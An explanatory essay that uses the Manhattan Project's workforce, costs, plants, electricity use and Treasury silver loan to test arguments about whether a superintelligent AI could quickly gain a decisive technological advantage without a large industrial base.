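# The Industrial and Economic Scale of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Comparable Technology Projects

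## How the scale of a technology project is measured and why it matters for AI

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1946. The Apollo program, which ran from 1960 to 1973, landed American astronauts on the Moon. Each employed hundreds of thousands of people and took a measurable share of national output. Policymakers still invoke them to describe very large technical efforts, now including artificial intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recounts that in November 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work.

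Both projects drew on an industrial base, meaning the factories, power supply, mines, transport and skilled workers available to them. A good deal of strategy depends on whether a superintelligent AI could quickly produce a decisive technology without a vast industrial base, even if past ones needed it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race toward AGI to the expectation that the first state to get there will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Rivals may get years of warning if that advantage depends on factories that nobody has built yet, but only weeks if it doesn't.

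### Decisive technologies and fast takeoff

A decisive technology lets its first holder prevail over rivals who lack it, and states have long looked for one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares the breakthroughs that AI might bring with the arrival of nuclear weapons. Jim Mitre of RAND warned a US Senate subcommittee of the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon" (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025).

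Decisive strategic advantage is a stronger term, defined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a chapter guide for a reading group on the book, gives the meaning as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". How much advantage is sufficient depends on the holder's rivals. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder might have to withstand every existing or future attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, the new capability would now have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals can keep up with gradual gains,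 and it would have to undo a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a decisive technology. Japan surrendered a few days after the second one fell, although historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed. It is less clear whether the brief American monopoly also gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader argued that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with the few bombs it had, replenished its stock quickly and dominated the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle that now, but the first reader's scenario requires plants that could produce more bombs quickly, so the strategic value of the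 monopoly depended on production.

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a higher standard: a system more capable than large organizations of humans, which would include the entire staff of something like the Manhattan Project. The paper says that such a system would not be omnipotent, and it does not assume that the system could rearrange matter at will with microscopic robots.

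A fast takeoff is AI's move from roughly human level to superintelligence in days to months. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes tighter definitions, including Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "weeks or less". Speed matters because a project can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far enough ahead of the next one. In the historical examples that Grace summarizes from Bostrom, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. A three-month takeoff would end before a rival six months behind had started its own.

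Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, disputes that reasoning. He argues that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he finds conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team would only have to overpower the world's militaries. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than those militaries.

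Debates about AI often treat becoming very intelligent and building a weapon as the same achievement. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, separates two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that enough such AIs could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the specific technologies would be to build. Industrial history is relevant to this second claim.

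### The argument from industrial history

The historical case for doubting a quick technological victory by AI has four premises:

1. Past decisive technologies needed large industry.
2. The need came from physics and production, not from slow thinking.
3. An AI would face the same need.
4. Industry takes years to build, and rivals can see it.

If all four hold, an AI that became superintelligent in a month would still wait years for a decisive technology, with other states watching.

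People do argue this way, though seldom in full. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found two speakers who reasoned that advanced AI needs specialized computing infrastructure, that this takes years to build, and that society will therefore have time to notice and respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains a version about weapons. On a view it associates with the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics is comparatively slow, so AI may not speed up manufacturing enough to bring a decisive advantage, at least in the short term. These arguments are separate, because an AI that already runs in existing data centers could begin work without new ones but would still need factories to make what it designs.

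How well the first premise holds depends on the choice of cases. The Manhattan Project and the Soviet atomic project are the strongest cases for it. Apollo supports only the related claim that very hard engineering needs large industry, because landing on the Moon did not let the United States prevail over anyone. The nuclear programs of smaller and poorer states show how small a project can be and still succeed. Biological weapons programs, which ranged from a Soviet state network to the work of a Japanese religious sect, test whether a dangerous technology needs much industry at all.

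Some of the industry in even the largest projects may have been avoidable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the Manhattan Project produced two different bomb materials because of uncertainty over which production methods would work. A better-informed project might have skipped one of them, so part of the cost came from a lack of knowledge. The German and Japanese wartime programs help to distinguish a lack of ideas from a lack of industrial plant. The Soviet project is closer to an experiment because spies had supplied it with American secrets, so what the country still had to build roughly measures how much industry is needed even when the knowledge is available. Luuk points out more generally that physical experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

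The third premise is the least secure because no past case involves a superintelligence. An AI would face the same physics but could choose a different technology. Mitre's own example of a wonder weapon, great skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, requires no new factory. An AI might also order from existing factories. The closest precedents for such shortcuts are biological weapons programs and the smaller nuclear states. However, some forecasts of AI dominance rely on industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the expectation that advanced AI will yield novel weapons and defenses, and it reports one scenario in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

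The speed of construction also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI that improves itself, in which power, cooling and data centers expand only as fast as physical construction allows. That can still be fast. The Manhattan Project went from discussions and plans on paper in late 1942 to its peak workforce 22 months later, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), which uses the project's personnel records. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on AI and robots, goes further and envisions robot factories that copy themselves about once a year.

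A project's scale also affects whether it can be kept secret. Katzke and Futerman consider a secret superintelligence project "likely impossible given the scale required", and they expect rivals who foresee a decisive advantage to try to prevent it. The Manhattan Project complicates their argument. In February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check while, in a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they "remained completely in the dark". Large plants are hard to hide, but it may be possible to conceal what they are for. AI data centers are a current test of how quickly large facilities can be built and how visible they are.

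### Why fissile material takes a factory

The atomic bomb is the main example in this argument, and its industrial needs stem from fissile material. Neutrons can split the atoms of this material in a self-sustaining chain reaction, where each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. The two fissile materials that matter here are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are isotopes, atoms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Chemists normally separate substances by the way they react, but isotopes of uranium react almost identically, so a plant has to rely on a difference in mass of a little over one percent. Each pass gains little, and the plant has to repeat the process many times on a great deal of uranium, because a tonne of the natural metal contains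 only about seven kilograms of uranium-235. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment, and *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), from the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it as the main barrier to producing uranium suitable for weapons.

Plutonium avoids that problem, but practically none occurs in nature, according to IEER's *Fissile Material Basics*, a primer from an American research institute. Nuclear reactors make it by exposing uranium to neutrons. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can then be separated chemically, but used reactor fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. A state that wants to make weapon material therefore needs either an enrichment plant or reactors together with a shielded chemical plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists names the lack of weapon-usable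 material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built plants or ran them. The employment graph that Wellerstein reproduces shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, against a peak of 125,310 for the whole project. The production plants needed research and engineering too, so these figures only roughly separate research from production.

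### Measuring a project's size

An enrichment plant can be compared with a Moon rocket or a data center on five measures: workforce, share of national output, electricity, materials and facilities.

Workforce is the easiest measure of scale to picture and to get wrong, because peak and cumulative figures can differ widely. The usual figure for the Manhattan Project, about 125,000, is its peak workforce, the largest number employed at one time. For the cumulative workforce, everyone who worked there at any point, Wellerstein found about 610,000 hires up to the end of 1946 and estimates that some 485,000 people worked on the bombs up to August 1945. The gap is due to turnover. In an average month, 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers and 17 percent of Oak Ridge's left. The estimate is rough because it applies one replacement rate to the whole project and may count people twice if they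 quit and later signed on again. The peak was about 0.2 percent of the American labor force and the wartime total about 0.9 percent, so comparing one project's peak with another's total can be off by a factor of four.

Analysts usually adjust old budgets for inflation, which accounts for changes in what a dollar buys but not for growth in the economy. Dividing a year's spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in that year, gives a better idea of the burden. The Congressional Research Service calculated both measures for three American programs.

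| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Peak share of GDP | Peak share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project in total, and energy research cost more than either. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had the same peak share of GDP, because Apollo drew on a much larger economy and spread its spending over more years. Energy research had a far smaller peak share. The last column is less useful for comparing wartime and peacetime projects, because wartime federal budgets were so large that even the atomic bomb took up a modest share. The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak spending to 1946, but the peak was in 1944.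 Monthly figures from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, which a commenter posted under Wellerstein's article, show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946.

Spending figures can also hide a physical shortage that a count of materials would reveal. The Manhattan Project cost less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war, yet Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, a popular history, estimates that it was consuming over half of all Army construction labor and steel in 1943. Electricity is the most direct link between the 1940s and the 2020s, because enrichment plants and data centers both use large amounts of it. Facilities, meaning the number and size of the buildings and the time they take to finish, determine how soon a project can produce anything, and they are also what an outside observer is most likely to see.

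All of these figures can leave out the inherited base, meaning the industry that existed before the project and is not in its budget. The Manhattan Project bought steel from mills that others had paid to build. Its employment figures omit the subcontracted workers who supplied its raw materials and who, Veterans Breakfast Club suggests, probably outnumbered the direct staff. Its budget also excluded the B-29, the bomber that carried the bombs to Japan, which cost about $3 billion against the project's $2 billion. The B-29 was a parallel program rather than part of the inherited base, but leaving it out also understates the scale of the effort. The problem is worst for projects that look cheap. A small state that buys machine tools abroad, or an AI company that rents computing power in existing data centers, can report few employees and a modest budget while relying on industry that others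 spent decades building.

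## The Manhattan Project's workforce, cost and plants

The Manhattan Engineer District, the US Army organization that ran the atomic bomb project from 1942 to 1946, tracked its hiring and spending monthly. Its records show about two years of rapid construction, followed by a smaller workforce that ran the finished plants. Most of the work took place at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where contractors enriched uranium, and at Hanford, Washington, where the chemical company DuPont made plutonium.

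### The employment curve

The Manhattan District's personnel history lists employment by month from April 1944, when the construction force reached a high of about 90,000. Total employment peaked in June 1944.

| Month | Construction | Operations and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
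| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

Two-thirds of the 125,000 people usually cited as the project's workforce were construction workers. Operators and researchers outnumbered construction workers only from November 1944. The table covers contractors' employees, so it appears to leave out the soldiers the Army assigned to the project. The authorized number of enlisted men eventually reached 6,032.

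The turnover that pushed total hires to almost five times the peak workforce also forced the contractors to recruit constantly. Hanford had about 43,800 construction workers at its peak, so losing 20 percent a month meant hiring almost 9,000 people a month to stay the same size. Oak Ridge's construction force peaked at 46,600 and lost 17 percent a month, or nearly 8,000 people. In its history of Hanford's construction, the Manhattan District (1946) reports that recruiters interviewed 262,040 people for the site and hired 94,307, more than twice its peak construction workforce, at an average cost of $52.39 each.

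Both turnover rates come from three-month periods in the first half of 1944, when the crews were near their largest. Turnover was lower among operators, averaging 6.6 percent a month in early 1945 at Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of Oak Ridge's enrichment plants.

That difference affects Wellerstein's estimate of 485,000 wartime workers. He used a single replacement rate of about 17 percent a month, which implies about 125,000 postwar hires. But most employees were operators by then. If only 6.6 percent of them needed replacing each month, postwar hires would come to about 50,000, and the wartime figure would rise to about 560,000. Correcting for people who came back and were counted twice would lower it. The records support no estimate more exact than "about half a million", which was roughly one American in 270. The peak workforce was closer to one in 1,100.

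At Hanford, about three workers resigned for every one the contractors fired. In exit interviews, 26 percent of those who resigned cited their own illness, and excessive dust had caused about a quarter of those cases. Another 14 percent had found a different job, 13 percent blamed working conditions and only 2 percent complained about wages.

Pay probably mattered more than the interviews suggest. In August 1943 DuPont cut Hanford's working week from 58 hours to 48, against the advice of General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project. According to the Manhattan District, electricians, steamfitters and other scarce tradesmen then began leaving in much larger numbers. The next month Groves ordered a 54-hour week, which reduced turnover and brought in more recruits. The District concluded that longer hours with more take-home pay often worked better than exit interviews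 or recruiting drives.

### Where the money went

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, far more than planned. The Congressional Research Service cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research for President Roosevelt, guessed $400 million and called it "a serious figure". Wellerstein (2013) points out in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that the final cost was five times Bush's guess, and that secrecy masked the overrun.

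By the end of 1945 the project had spent $1.89 billion. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks the total down by site and separates "plant" from "operations". The official historians who compiled the figures did not define those terms. Wellerstein guesses that plant covers construction and large one-off purchases, and that operations covers daily running costs such as wages and electricity.

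| Site or activity | Cost (millions of 1940s dollars) | Share of total | Portion spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants (a back-up) | 27 | 1% | 59% |
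| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Wellerstein estimates that about 80 percent of the project's spending went on producing fissile material and 4 percent on Los Alamos. The 80 percent figure depends a little on what is included. Hanford and the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge account for 74 percent. Adding Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities brings the total to 82 percent, and adding raw materials brings it to 88 percent. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

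Almost three-quarters of the money went into plants, so dividing the total by the number of bombs gives a misleading cost per bomb. Brookings, the Washington research institute, calculates an average of $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars by dividing the cost up to August 1945 by four bombs, one of which had not been used when Japan surrendered. The next bomb would have cost far less because the plants already existed, but nobody seems to have kept the accounts that would show how much less.

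As a rough estimate from the table, a designer who made Los Alamos and all other research unnecessary would have cut the project's cost by about 8 percent. Knowing in advance which way of making fissile material to choose would have saved much more. Two of the three bombs exploded in 1945 used plutonium from Hanford. Without uranium enrichment, the project would have cost about $700 million, or 37 percent of what it actually spent. That figure includes all of the project's special materials, research and overhead, as well as the Oak Ridge laboratory that supported the plutonium work. Perfect foresight might therefore have saved more than half of the expense, though the project would still have needed Hanford.

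### The peak share of national output

The project's monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $68 million that November. It peaked at $111.4 million in August 1944, two months after employment did. Wellerstein's article takes these figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

American GDP in 1944 was roughly $220 billion, or a little over $18 billion a month. The project took about 0.6 percent of national output in August 1944. Its spending for all of 1944, $939 million, was about 0.43 percent of GDP.

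This agrees with the Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4 percent, which therefore fits 1944 rather than 1946, the year given in a note to its table. In 1946 the share was only about 0.13 percent. The table's other figure, 1.0 percent of federal spending, also fits 1944, when the government spent about $91 billion.

The project's share of output can also help estimate how many workers the employment records miss. The price of a pump or a steel beam includes the wages of whoever made it, so the project's spending covers its suppliers' labor as well as its own. That is probably the main reason the project took about 0.4 percent of output with only 0.2 percent of the labor force. If its suppliers' workers were about as productive as the average American worker, the project occupied roughly 250,000 people at its height, about half of them employed by suppliers.

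One commenter under Wellerstein's article argued for a much higher figure, saying that a count of everyone who supported the project might reach 10 percent of the American workforce, or more than five million people. A project that spent 0.4 percent of national output could not have paid that many people.

### Hanford

A single company designed, built and ran the Hanford site. Groves wanted a second location after concluding that Oak Ridge was too small to hold the plutonium plants as well. According to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works*, the government began to acquire 400,000 acres along the Columbia River, an area more than half the size of Rhode Island. The government removed most of the 1,500 residents by mid-July 1943. The site had rail and power lines but no other essential support facilities.

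Much of the land served as a safety margin. DuPont and the Army placed the three reactors about six miles apart and the chemical plants about ten miles south of them. They could not house workers beside the plants, as was usual, so they built a temporary camp about six miles from the nearest production area. The camp held about 50,000 people in July 1944 and had mess halls, schools, a hospital, churches, theaters and a library.

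According to the Manhattan District, housing took precedence over all other work at Hanford because workers needed somewhere to live while they built the reactors. Building the camp drew so many workers away from the production areas that the builders switched to prefabricated huts. Contractors also built a permanent town at Richland, for up to 17,500 residents, to house the people who would run the plants.

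Each reactor site covered about a square mile. Its river pump house, storage and settling basins, filtration plant and huge motor-driven pumps supplied the reactor with cooling water from the Columbia. Another group of buildings prepared the uranium and, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, produced more than a million pieces of fuel.

Trains carried the irradiated uranium from the reactors to the separation plants, where operators extracted the plutonium. These concrete buildings were 800 feet long and 102 feet high, and workers called them "Queen Marys" after the ocean liner. DuPont built three, ran two and used the third for training. According to a Department of Energy photo caption, one of them, T Plant, was meant to yield about half a pound of plutonium a day from a ton of irradiated uranium.

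DuPont had long experience building and running chemical works but none in nuclear physics. Its executives first told Groves that the project seemed beyond human capability. The company eventually accepted the job for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it reportedly committed about 90 percent of its engineering staff and resources to the Manhattan Project. According to the Nuclear Museum, its engineers had to scale up the physicist Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago by a factor of thousands, without time for rigorous testing or a long pilot stage. They began work on all the production areas at once in March 1943, while the designs were still changing, and some of the changes delayed construction.

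Over two years DuPont placed about 47,000 purchase orders for Hanford, and the railroads delivered 40,000 carloads of material. About 900 buses carried workers to and from work. The Manhattan District puts the cost of construction at $348 million, of which only about $250 million went on the main plant. The site cost $390 million in total, and most of the roughly $40 million beyond construction paid for running it until the end of 1945.

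Hanford also depended on existing infrastructure and expertise that hardly appear in its budget. It bought electricity from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sold the output of the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams. The government had built the dams for other purposes, and Hanford paid only for the power it used. A high-voltage line between the two dams already crossed the site, which was one reason for choosing it. Groves could also hire DuPont's existing engineering department within weeks, which would have been too little time to create one.

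Hanford's first reactor started up on September 27, 1944, about 18 months after construction began. The first small shipment of plutonium reached Los Alamos on February 2, 1945, and larger quantities followed by May. Hanford took almost two years to deliver any plutonium, even though one of the country's most capable companies was in charge and a priority rating put its orders ahead of nearly everyone else's.

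### How large the project was for the United States

The physicist Niels Bohr had predicted that nobody could build the bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When he saw Los Alamos and learned about the rest of the project, he reportedly told his colleague Edward Teller that the Americans had done just that. The remark fairly describes Oak Ridge or Hanford, but it greatly overstates the project's burden on the American economy.

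Brookings estimates that the United States spent $20 billion in 1996 dollars on the atomic bomb up to August 1945, about 0.6 percent of the $3.3 trillion it spent on the entire war. In the same dollars, it spent $64 billion on tanks, $31.5 billion on conventional bombs, mines and grenades, and $24 billion on small arms, excluding ammunition. Heavy field artillery, at $4 billion, was one of the few categories that cost less than the atomic bomb.

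Those categories cover many types of weapon, so the B-29 bomber is a better comparison. The round figure of $3 billion for its cost is uncertain. Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* gives $3.7 billion for 3,943 aircraft, or about $940,000 each.

That average looks high for the aircraft alone. Nuclear Companion's *Boeing B-29 Superfortress Facts* lists an early production aircraft at $971,373 and a late one at $495,780, so the average should be well below the early price. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein multiplied a unit cost of about $640,000 by 3,970 aircraft and got $2.5 billion, excluding research and development. Even on the low estimate, the B-29 cost more than the bomb, and it may have cost nearly twice as much.

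The B-29 program produced almost 4,000 aircraft. The Manhattan Project had no usable bomb until the summer of 1945, when it had spent most of its $2 billion, and it had made only four by the time Japan surrendered. Brookings leaves out the $76 million (in 1996 dollars) spent on modifying 46 B-29s to carry the bombs, training their crews and supporting their Pacific base, but including it would barely change the comparison.

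The Manhattan Project was enormous for a project that produced so few weapons, but modest relative to the wartime economy. It put more strain on particular resources, including skilled trades and construction steel. It also took a larger share of the country's inventive effort than of its output. Wellerstein found that the project's patent office had filed 1,250 secret applications by the start of 1947, equal to about 1.5 percent of all patent applications filed in the United States in 1946.

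The project looked modest because the American economy was so large. The United States could put 0.4 percent of a year's output into a weapon that might not work while building thousands of heavy bombers. In an economy one-tenth as large, the same plants would have taken about 4 percent of output in the peak year. Such a country would also have needed its own equivalents of DuPont and the Columbia River dams.

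## Electricity, silver and construction at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge cost three times as much as Hanford, mostly because the Army built three enrichment plants there, code-named Y-12, K-25 and S-50, each using a different method. When construction began in 1943, nobody had enriched uranium in quantity, and Groves could not know which method would succeed in time for the war.

### How the three plants worked

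Y-12 used magnets to separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium atoms. Its machines, called calutrons, gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a magnetic field inside a vacuum tank. The field bent their paths into circles, and the lighter uranium-235 atoms followed slightly tighter circles, so a pocket placed in their path could catch them. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed calutrons at the University of California, Berkeley.

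A calutron could enrich uranium a great deal in one pass, but its beam carried very little material, so Y-12 needed hundreds of tanks. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN*, an early plan called for 2,000 sources and collectors to separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, or a twentieth of a gram each. *The atomic bomb* (2026) puts the enriched uranium available for the Hiroshima bomb at about 64 kilograms. Collecting it at the planned rate would have taken about a year and a half.

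K-25 used gaseous diffusion. Pumps pushed uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules move faster, so they pass through slightly more often. Because each pass changed the mixture so little, K-25 repeated the step in about 3,000 stages. Even a pinhole leak in its hundreds of miles of pipe was a serious problem.

S-50 used heat to separate uranium isotopes. Each of its 2,142 columns was 48 feet high and held uranium hexafluoride between a hot wall and a cold wall. Molecules containing uranium-235 tended to drift toward the hot side. The building was fairly small, but the columns needed so much steam that Groves put them beside K-25's power station.

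The costs of Y-12 and S-50 in this table come from Wellerstein's breakdown of the project's spending, and K-25's comes from the museum.

| Plant | Cost to the end of 1945 | Size | Highest enrichment in the final sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 | about $16 million | one main building, about 1 acre | 0.9% |
| K-25 | $512 million | one building, 44 acres | 23% |
| Y-12 | about $480 million | more than 200 buildings on 825 acres | about 90% |

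K-25 was a four-story, U-shaped building half a mile long and 1,000 feet across, and it covered about 1.9 million square feet of ground. People often describe it as a mile long, which is roughly the combined length of its two arms. S-50's main building measured only 522 by 82 feet, according to a Department of Energy caption (2013).

Y-12 employed 22,000 people at its peak, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge*. Many of the calutron operators were young women who had just left high school. K-25 was highly automated and needed about 9,000 people working in three shifts.

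The Army first intended K-25 to enrich uranium all the way to weapon grade. By the spring of 1944 K-25 still lacked a workable barrier and Y-12 was producing far less than planned, so Groves decided to combine the methods. In the final arrangement, described in the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, S-50 raised the uranium-235 content from 0.7 to 0.9 percent. K-25 enriched that material to 1.1 percent at first, then to 7 percent and eventually 23 percent as more of its stages came into use, and Y-12 enriched it the rest of the way to weapon grade.

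The sequence helped because a calutron handled about the same number of atoms whatever the mixture. Material from S-50 contained about a quarter more uranium-235 than natural uranium, so the same calutrons could in principle collect about a quarter more of it. Material containing 7 percent uranium-235 would have raised their output tenfold. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, coordinated the flow between the plants. Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge* partly attributes the rise in output during the winter of 1944–45 to his schedule.

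### Building before the designs were ready

In January 1943 Groves shocked his contractors by telling them to have Y-12's first "racetrack", an oval of 96 calutron tanks and their magnets, running by July 1. The engineering firm Stone & Webster broke ground in February, and soon its draftsmen could not produce blueprints fast enough for the builders. The firm interviewed about 400,000 people to find its workers, according to the Manhattan District. Atomic Archive's *Construction of Y-12* reports that the job took 38 million board feet of lumber, and that shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators were the worst threat to the schedule.

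In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as previously estimated. In September Groves authorized an extension that more than doubled the size of Y-12. Its two largest buildings were each about 540 feet long, 312 feet wide and 90 feet high.

Y-12 had no full pilot plant, so its engineers found the faults only by running the production plant. When they started the first racetrack in autumn 1943, the magnets pulled the 14-ton tanks out of line, welds failed and the tanks leaked. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the racetrack down in December and sent the coils back to their manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

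The builders of K-25 had completed about a third of the plant before anyone had a working barrier. They also had to build its power station without knowing how fast the compressors would turn. The K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* explains that the electrical engineers therefore designed the station to supply current at many frequencies. Nearly all of K-25 ended up running on the ordinary American frequency of 60 cycles per second, so much of that flexibility was unnecessary. The station had a capacity of 238 megawatts, compared with 132 for the nearby Norris Dam.

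S-50 went up much faster. According to the K-25 History Center, the H. K. Ferguson Company, an engineering firm from Cleveland, broke ground on July 6, 1944, and delivered the plant's first product by Halloween, 117 days later. Histories usually report that Ferguson completed S-50 in 69 days, but only a small part of the plant had started up by then, in mid-September, and Atomic Archive describes it as still unfinished that winter. Ferguson could build quickly because it had a Navy pilot plant to copy and K-25's power station was already there to supply steam.

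Planners originally designed the town of Oak Ridge for 13,000 residents. By the summer of 1943 the estimate was 45,000, and in 1945 the population reached 75,000, which made it the fifth-largest city in Tennessee. Builders sometimes delivered 30 or 40 finished houses a day. Another 15,000 people lived in a camp called Happy Valley beside K-25, and half of that plant's construction force had to commute.

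### Oak Ridge's share of American electricity

In his 1987 autobiography, Nichols wrote that Oak Ridge at full operation consumed one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. A Department of Energy history repeated the figure, but the physicist Cameron Reed shows in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that it is about 16 times too high.

Oak Ridge's electricity consumption peaked in August 1945, at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month. That was about 0.9 percent of average monthly generation in the United States from 1943 to 1945, which was about 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours (272.8 billion a year).

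Oak Ridge also could not have received as much power as Nichols's figure implies. One-seventh of national generation would have been a steady 4,400 megawatts or so, but in mid-1945 the site's transmission facilities could deliver at most 310 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplied most of the power, had a total capacity of only 2,507 megawatts.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of TVA capacity. Oak Ridge's 310 megawatts was about 12 percent, or one-eighth, of TVA's 2,507 megawatts, which is close to Nichols's one-seventh. The match may have been closer earlier, when TVA had less capacity. TVA had only 1,493 megawatts in November 1942, and 310 megawatts would have been exactly one-seventh of its capacity when it reached 2,170. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has found evidence of what Nichols meant.

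Even 0.9 percent was a large share for one site, and it exceeded the whole Manhattan Project's share of national output at its peak. Most of the power went to Y-12, which used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and the end of July 1945. That is 25 million kilowatt-hours for each of the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium available for the Hiroshima bomb. Reed says his household uses about 600 kilowatt-hours a month, so it would take about 3,500 years to use as much electricity as one kilogram required.

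The result is only a rough guide to what the process needed. It includes months when the racetracks were running badly, and it leaves out the energy S-50 and K-25 used to partly enrich some of the material. The 64 kilograms were also not pure uranium-235. At the 80 to 89 percent enrichment that *The atomic bomb* gives as typical, Y-12 used roughly 30 million kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of uranium-235. In total, Y-12 used about 100 times the energy the bomb released.

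### The Treasury's silver

Y-12's magnets needed enormous coils of metal that conducted electricity well. Preliminary plans in the summer of 1942 called for 5,000 tons of copper, according to an article in The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin collectors. Copper was scarce because other war industries needed it and strikes had disrupted production.

Silver conducts electricity better than copper, and the US Treasury had plenty of it. Time's *Silver in Overalls* (1941) reports that about 42,000 tons lay idle in vaults, left over from a New Deal program that bought silver to keep western miners at work. On August 3, 1942, Nichols asked the Treasury for a loan of silver for the Army. Time's *Silver in Uniform* describes a plan to lend silver to war plants as well, including at least 14,000 tons for the aluminum producer Alcoa, which also needed a substitute for copper conductors.

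The silver left the West Point depository in New York State as bars between October 1942 and September 1944, according to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*. A plant in Carteret, New Jersey, cast the bars into cylinders, and the Phelps Dodge copper works at nearby Bayway rolled these into strips 40 feet long. Trains with armed guards took the strips to Milwaukee, where the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers wound them into coils and sealed them in steel cases for Y-12. Some of the silver became busbars, the heavy conductors that carried current around the racetracks. The coils that failed in December 1943 had to go back to Allis-Chalmers for cleaning.

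The silver loan eventually reached 14,700 tons, according to *Our Hidden Past*, a short film from Y-12, the complex that now occupies the site. The early plans called for 5,000 tons of copper, which has the same volume as a little under 6,000 tons of silver. The loan was about two and a half times that, probably because Groves had more than doubled the plant.

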